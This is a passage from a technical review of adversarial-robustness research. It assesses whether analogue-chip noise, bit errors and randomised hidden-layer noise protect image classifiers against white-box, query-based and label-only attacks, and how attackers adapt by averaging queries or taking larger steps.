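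They also compared noise that stays fixed after programming with noise that the simulator redrew for each batch of images. Both types lowered clean accuracy by 5 points at almost the same strength, with standard deviations of 0.389 and 0.41 for output noise and 0.123 and 0.125 for weight noise. The attack success rates were also about the same. The only clear difference was that clean accuracy varied more with fixed noise, because each draw stayed in place for the whole test.

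Lammie and colleagues do not state whether the attacker faced the same fixed noise when making the images and when testing them, and the interpretation of this result depends on that. If the noise was the same, the protection cannot have come from unpredictability, because the attacker had access to the exact network. If the simulator drew a new fixed pattern for the test, the attacker was working with the wrong pattern in both cases, and we would expect similar results.

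### Attacking through the chip

The most demanding test gave the attacker full access to the chip. In this hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker uses the chip itself while designing the image. PGD needs a gradient, but the chip cannot compute one, and its actual weights differ from those that the developer tried to program. Lammie and colleagues worked around this as follows:

1. They sent 2,000 random inputs x through each crossbar and measured the outputs y. They then estimated its weights as the matrix G that minimised the total error, Σ‖Gx − y‖.
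2. They ran the current image through the chip and recorded the inputs to each layer and the final scores.
3. They put the estimated weights and the recorded values into a software copy of the network and computed the gradient there, treating rounding as the identity function.
4. They took a PGD step and returned to step 2 with the new image.

They also used the chip's own outputs to run a OnePixel attack, which needs no gradient. Each step depended on the result of the previous one, so the attacks were slow enough for the conductances to drift. In the PGD attack, re-estimating the weights could correct for the drift. The tests used 1,000 images, 100 from each category.

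The attacks generated on the chip itself fooled it more often than those generated on its simulated version, so the main test had overstated the chip's robustness. They still succeeded less often than the same kinds of attack on the digital accelerator, which is the strongest evidence so far that hardware noise offers some protection against an informed attacker. Unlike in the crossbar simulations of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the attacks also worked better when the attacker knew more, as expected.

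However, the procedure as described runs the chip only once per step and does not average gradients over repeated runs (expectation over transformation). The 2,000 measurements average out much of the noise in the estimated weights, but the recorded activations and scores still contain the noise of a single run. The gradients were probably less erratic than those of stochastic activation pruning, so averaging them might improve the attack only slightly. But without a test of averaging, some of the remaining advantage could still come from noisy gradients rather than from a network that is harder to fool.

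A tester could check this by averaging over more and more runs, as in the test suggested above for the hybrid-memory design. If the attack's success rate levelled off below its rate against the digital accelerator, the case for real protection would be much stronger. Each attack would take many times longer, so the tester would need to re-estimate the weights often to keep up with the drift.

Lammie and colleagues argue that adversarial images made for one analogue chip are specific to it, which would make large-scale attacks harder. But in their main test, images made on the simulated chip fooled the real chip about as often as they fooled the simulation. An attacker with a good general model of such chips could therefore get most of the effect without access to the particular chip under attack.

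### Larger networks, drift and later work

Lammie and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations of two larger networks, with the simulated analogue chip the hardest version to attack in both cases. One network classified photographs into 10,000 species of plants and animals, and its clean accuracy fell from 60.09% in the original software version to 57.66% on the simulated chip. The other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which predicted whether one sentence followed from another. Its accuracy fell from 86.20% to 81.96%.

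The amount of noise also changes with time. In a simulation of the CIFAR-10 network, drift reduced clean accuracy from 87.06% immediately after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often as the chip drifted, but the classifier also made many more mistakes on ordinary images.

This instability is a problem for noise-aware training. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained for one level of noise lose accuracy when the hardware has a different level. Varying the noise level during training raised a score for tolerance to changing noise on CIFAR-10 from 72.3% to 97.3%, where 100% is the best result possible when the training noise matches the hardware exactly. The score measures accuracy under hardware noise rather than under attack, so it does not show whether a network this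 tolerant of noise would keep the protection that Lammie and colleagues observed.

*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2024) simulated a small network with 32 hidden units and memory devices that were stuck at one value. Training with simulated faults made the network less vulnerable to FGSM, even when those faults did not match the real ones. The 2025 journal version describes the improvement as significant. The researchers suspect that the faults act like random noise during training and keep the network from relying too heavily on exact values. Because the training helps even when it doesn't match the hardware, much of the benefit probably comes from the training itself. However, FGSM is a weak test, and the network is far smaller than the one on the IBM chip.

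No published follow-up appears to have repeated the IBM attack with averaged gradients. The protection may shrink, because engineers are working to make analogue devices less noisy. Lammie and colleagues expect this and suggest that designers could deliberately keep some output noise, or add it to other kinds of accelerator, accepting a small loss of accuracy.

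## Attackers who can only query: random noise in hidden layers

An attacker who lacks the weights can still submit images and study the classifier's answers. Noise hinders this attacker more than one who has the weights, because the attack depends on very small differences between answers. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, a good attack may need only dozens of queries if the classifier returns a score for each category. An attack typically needs thousands when the classifier returns only a label.

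### Small differences, constant noise

An attacker who sees scores can estimate a gradient by finite differences. Let f(x) be the margin, u a random pattern of pixel changes and η a small step. Two queries give the slope in the direction u:

slope ≈ [f(x + ηu) − f(x)] / η

NES, an early attack of this type, repeats this for many patterns and combines the results into an estimated gradient. Square Attack and SignHunter need only the sign of the difference. They keep a change only if it lowers the margin.

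Suppose a step of 0.001 lowers the margin from 1.000 to 0.998, and every answer contains fresh bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. An ordinary user sees a margin close to 1 and always gets the right label. The attacker is looking for a difference of 0.002, but subtracting one noisy answer from another gives an error with a standard deviation of 0.028, which is 14 times as large. The attacker can average repeated answers or take a larger step:

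| Step | Answers averaged per image | Queries | Chance of the right sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 76 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 800 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 8 | 92 |

A step ten times as large saves the attacker the queries needed to average 100 answers, provided the margin keeps falling at the same rate, which it may not do over longer distances. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that raising the NES step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

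### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added Gaussian noise to the hidden features of trained networks, drawing new noise for every query. The defence needs no retraining. Their main theorem estimates how often the noise makes an attacker keep a harmful change or reject a useful one. It simplifies to

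P(wrong decision) ≈ (1/π) · arctan(r), where r = √(2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕL‖ / ‖∇ₓL‖

Here ν is the variance of the defender's noise and μ is the variance of the attacker's random step. The two gradients measure how strongly the margin L responds to the hidden features h and to the pixels x. The factor of 2 appears because both answers are noisy.

The attacker makes the wrong decision 25% of the time when r = 1, 40% when r = 3 and 47% when r = 10. The error rate never exceeds 50%, so noise can make the attacker's feedback random but not consistently wrong.

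The theorem assumes that the noise and the steps are small enough for the network to respond almost linearly. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output. They acknowledge that this makes every adversarial image for the original network also adversarial for the noisy one. Under these assumptions, the defence makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove any.

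### Choosing the layer

The formula ranks layers higher when the margin is more sensitive to their features, because the same noise then changes the scores more. But that sensitivity also puts clean images at risk, because noise changes an image's label when its margin is small relative to the gradient at that layer. The best layer is therefore one where the images with the largest gradients also have large margins.

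Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise works better in deeper layers, and they put it near the end of the network in their main tests. Their layer-by-layer results are less consistent. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries by Square Attack, with noise in one layer at a time. For the last column, they adjusted the noise so that it reduced clean accuracy by about 4% whichever layer it was in.

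| Network | Noisy layer | Accuracy with equal noise (%) | Accuracy with equal clean loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 1 | 56.7 | 41.0 |
| VGG | 4 | 52.5 | – |
| VGG | 8 | – | 68.9 |
| VGG | 12 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| VGG | 15 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| ViT | 1 | 77.3 | 67.5 |
| ViT | 4 | 75.3 | 69.0 |
| ViT | 8 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| ViT | 11 | 48.3 | 78.0 |

For ViT, a vision transformer, adding noise to the first layer works best when every layer gets the same noise. When the noise is set so that each layer loses the same accuracy on clean images, the last layer works best for ViT and the middle of the network works best for VGG.

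This helps explain why the hybrid-memory search chose early layers. The search set no limit on lost clean accuracy, so it did not penalise layers where noise caused more errors on ordinary images. It chose layer 1 of VGG19 on both datasets, but layer 1 was the worst choice in the VGG test that compared layers at equal loss of clean accuracy.

The attacks also differ. In the hybrid-memory tests, the errors had to change the label of an image the attacker had already finished, whereas in the query tests the noise disrupts the attacker's search for one. A layer that works well for one purpose may work poorly for the other, so the two results don't contradict each other.

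### Accuracy with and without noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, at an attack strength of 0.05. The table shows results for Square Attack with 10,000 queries. The last column gives the accuracy when noise is added to the pixels instead of the hidden layers, with a similar loss of accuracy on clean images. DeiT is another vision transformer.

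| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with hidden noise (%) | Attacked, no noise (%) | Attacked, hidden noise (%) | Attacked, pixel noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 80.37 → 78.43 | 0.2 | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 74.21 → 71.21 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 82.00 → 79.76 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 79.15 → 77.18 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
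| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 97.66 → 95.95 | 0.1 | 52.8 | 48.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 96.28 → 94.93 | 0.1 | 58.4 | 27.1 |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 98.40 → 96.29 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.86 → 95.96 | 0.0 | 62.7 | 61.2 |

These gains are far larger than the 2 to 8% claimed for hybrid memory, and they reduce clean accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Noise in hidden layers usually worked better than noise in the pixels, but the difference was small except on VGG19. SignHunter did more damage than Square Attack to several of the noisy networks. It left VGG19 at 42.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

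The scoring rule accounts for part of the gain. An attack counted as successful only if the image fooled the network in most of nine further runs. For ViT on ImageNet, with slightly less noise than in the table, accuracy after 10,000 queries was 60.2% under this rule and 44.8% when a single wrong answer counted as a success. The 44.8% figure is the relevant one where a single mistake is enough to cause harm.

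An attacker who has the model's weights can still find adversarial images easily. PGD with a smaller limit of 0.03 reduced the noisy VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.06%, compared with 3.71% without noise. The noisy ViT kept 26.01%, compared with 1.65% without noise, but Nguyen and colleagues do not mention averaging the gradients in that test.

### Repeating each query

The attacker's obvious reply is to submit each image M times and average the scores, which multiplies the queries per step by M.

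On CIFAR-10, Square Attack without averaging reduced the noisy VGG19's accuracy to 58.4% after 10,000 queries. When the attack averaged ten answers for each image it tried, the same number of queries reduced accuracy to 23.1%. With only 1,000 queries, averaging limited the attack to about 100 steps but still lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 46.7%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test averaging more than ten answers, which might reduce accuracy further.

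Qin and colleagues had expected averaging to have a limited effect. They studied noise in the pixels and proved an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. When the defender's noise is large relative to the attacker's step, the bound grows roughly with the square of the ratio of noise to step. The attacker may need fewer queries than the bound.

The first tests seemed consistent with the theory. With pixel noise of 0.02 and an NES step of 0.001, the attack failed on 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Averaging five answers, with five times the query budget, lowered the failure rate to 36.1%, and averaging ten, with ten times the budget, lowered it only to 34.2%. The average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 1,448 to 5,763.

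But the step in those tests was only a twentieth the size of the noise. Qin and colleagues then let the attacker tune both the step and the averaging against a WideResNet. NES failed only 5% of the time and Square Attack 11.6%, compared with 1% and 2% without the defence. The noise lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. Some other attacks still failed on about half the images or more, but an attacker could use NES or Square Attack instead.

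Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on noisy images, which let them raise the noise to 0.05 with a clean accuracy of 92.4%. NES then failed 51.6% of the time. Most of that came from the fine-tuning, since NES already failed 40.7% of the time against the fine-tuned network without noise at inference. The noise mattered more against Square Attack, raising its failure rate from 6.1% to 37.8%.

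Noise also combined well with adversarial training. Nguyen and colleagues tested a ResNet20 against 1,000 Square Attack queries. Its accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both. They did not report how the combination performed against attacks that use averaging.

### Attackers who see only the label

Hiding the network's scores from attackers does not protect it. RayS, an attack that uses only labels, reduced the noisy VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15.4%. Under Square Attack, which uses the scores, a network with nearly the same clean accuracy still reached 62.8%. RayS did more damage with less information, so the Square Attack figure cannot be a measure of the network's robustness.

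Other label-only attacks are easier to disrupt. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found that randomly changing one answer in 20 was enough to break HopSkipJump, a leading attack of this kind. HopSkipJump searches for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, so a single wrong label can send it to the wrong half. On MNIST, the typical change needed to reach the boundary rose from 0.006 to 0.022 on the paper's scale.

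Their own attack estimates how noisy the labels are near the boundary and makes only as many queries there as it needs. When one answer in ten was wrong, it still found changes of 0.006. Against pixel noise, random cropping and dropout (which randomly switches off hidden units), it worked about as well as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences add almost no robustness, although at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries.

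### Random noise and deliberate bias

In more recent tests, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, 2026) found weaker protection from noise than Nguyen and colleagues did, but they added the noise to the pixels or to the final scores. They list noise in hidden layers among their comparisons but give no results for it. The table shows how often attacks limited to 1,000 queries succeeded against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Bandit estimates gradients, and BruSLe changes only a few pixels.

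| Attack | No defence (%) | Noise in pixels (%) | Noise in scores (%) | Gradient confusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, L₂ | 82.7 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Square, L∞ | 99.4 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 30.7 |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0 | 66.5 | 38.8 | 14.5 |
| BruSLe | 79.8 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 38.6 |

The noise nearly stopped one attack and did little against others. It lowered clean accuracy by about 1%, while gradient confusion left clean accuracy unchanged. With either kind of noise, Square Attack still succeeded against 83.5% of ImageNet images.

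Gradient confusion distorts the reported scores to steer the attacker in a poor direction, but keeps the predicted label the same. The distortion is identical every time, so averaging cannot remove it. Averaging ten answers seems to have reduced Square Attack's success rate on a vision transformer from 33.8% to 24.0%, probably because the identical answers used up the query budget. A different adaptive attack, which reverses direction when it stops making progress, succeeded 30.1% of the time. Since the defence never changes a label, it should not hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

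### What carries over to bit errors

Bit errors that change on every run should obstruct queries much as Gaussian noise does. The drop in clean accuracy gives a rough way to compare the amount of noise. Moitra and Panda's errors lowered VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.61 points, and the heavier of Nguyen and colleagues' two main noise settings lowered the same type of network's accuracy by 2.7 points. Changing bit errors might therefore give substantial protection against a simple Square Attack, but averaging and larger steps should work against them as they do against Gaussian noise.

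Fixed errors add no noise between queries. If permanent faults lower the margin by 0.02 for both images in the finite-difference example, the attacker sees 0.980 and 0.978, and the difference is still 0.002. On a real chip, some stored bits may differ between the two images, so the effect of the faults will not always cancel exactly. This makes the scores slightly jagged, as rounding to 8 bits does even without errors, but a larger step should overcome both effects.

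Averaging cannot remove fixed errors, just as it cannot remove gradient confusion, but the attacker has no reason to remove them. With gradient confusion, the reported scores differ from the ones that determine the label. On a faulty chip, the same computation produces both, so an attacker who follows the chip's scores is searching for images that fool that chip. Simulated crossbars showed a large gain against Square Attack, but the attacker in that test had queried the digital network instead of the crossbar.

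Low-voltage memory seems to have both persistent and intermittent faults, and only the intermittent ones would slow a query attack. How much the delay matters depends on who controls the chip. An online service can charge for queries or limit them, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest blocking users who keep submitting the same image. But someone who owns a battery-powered device with a low-voltage chip can query it as often as they like.
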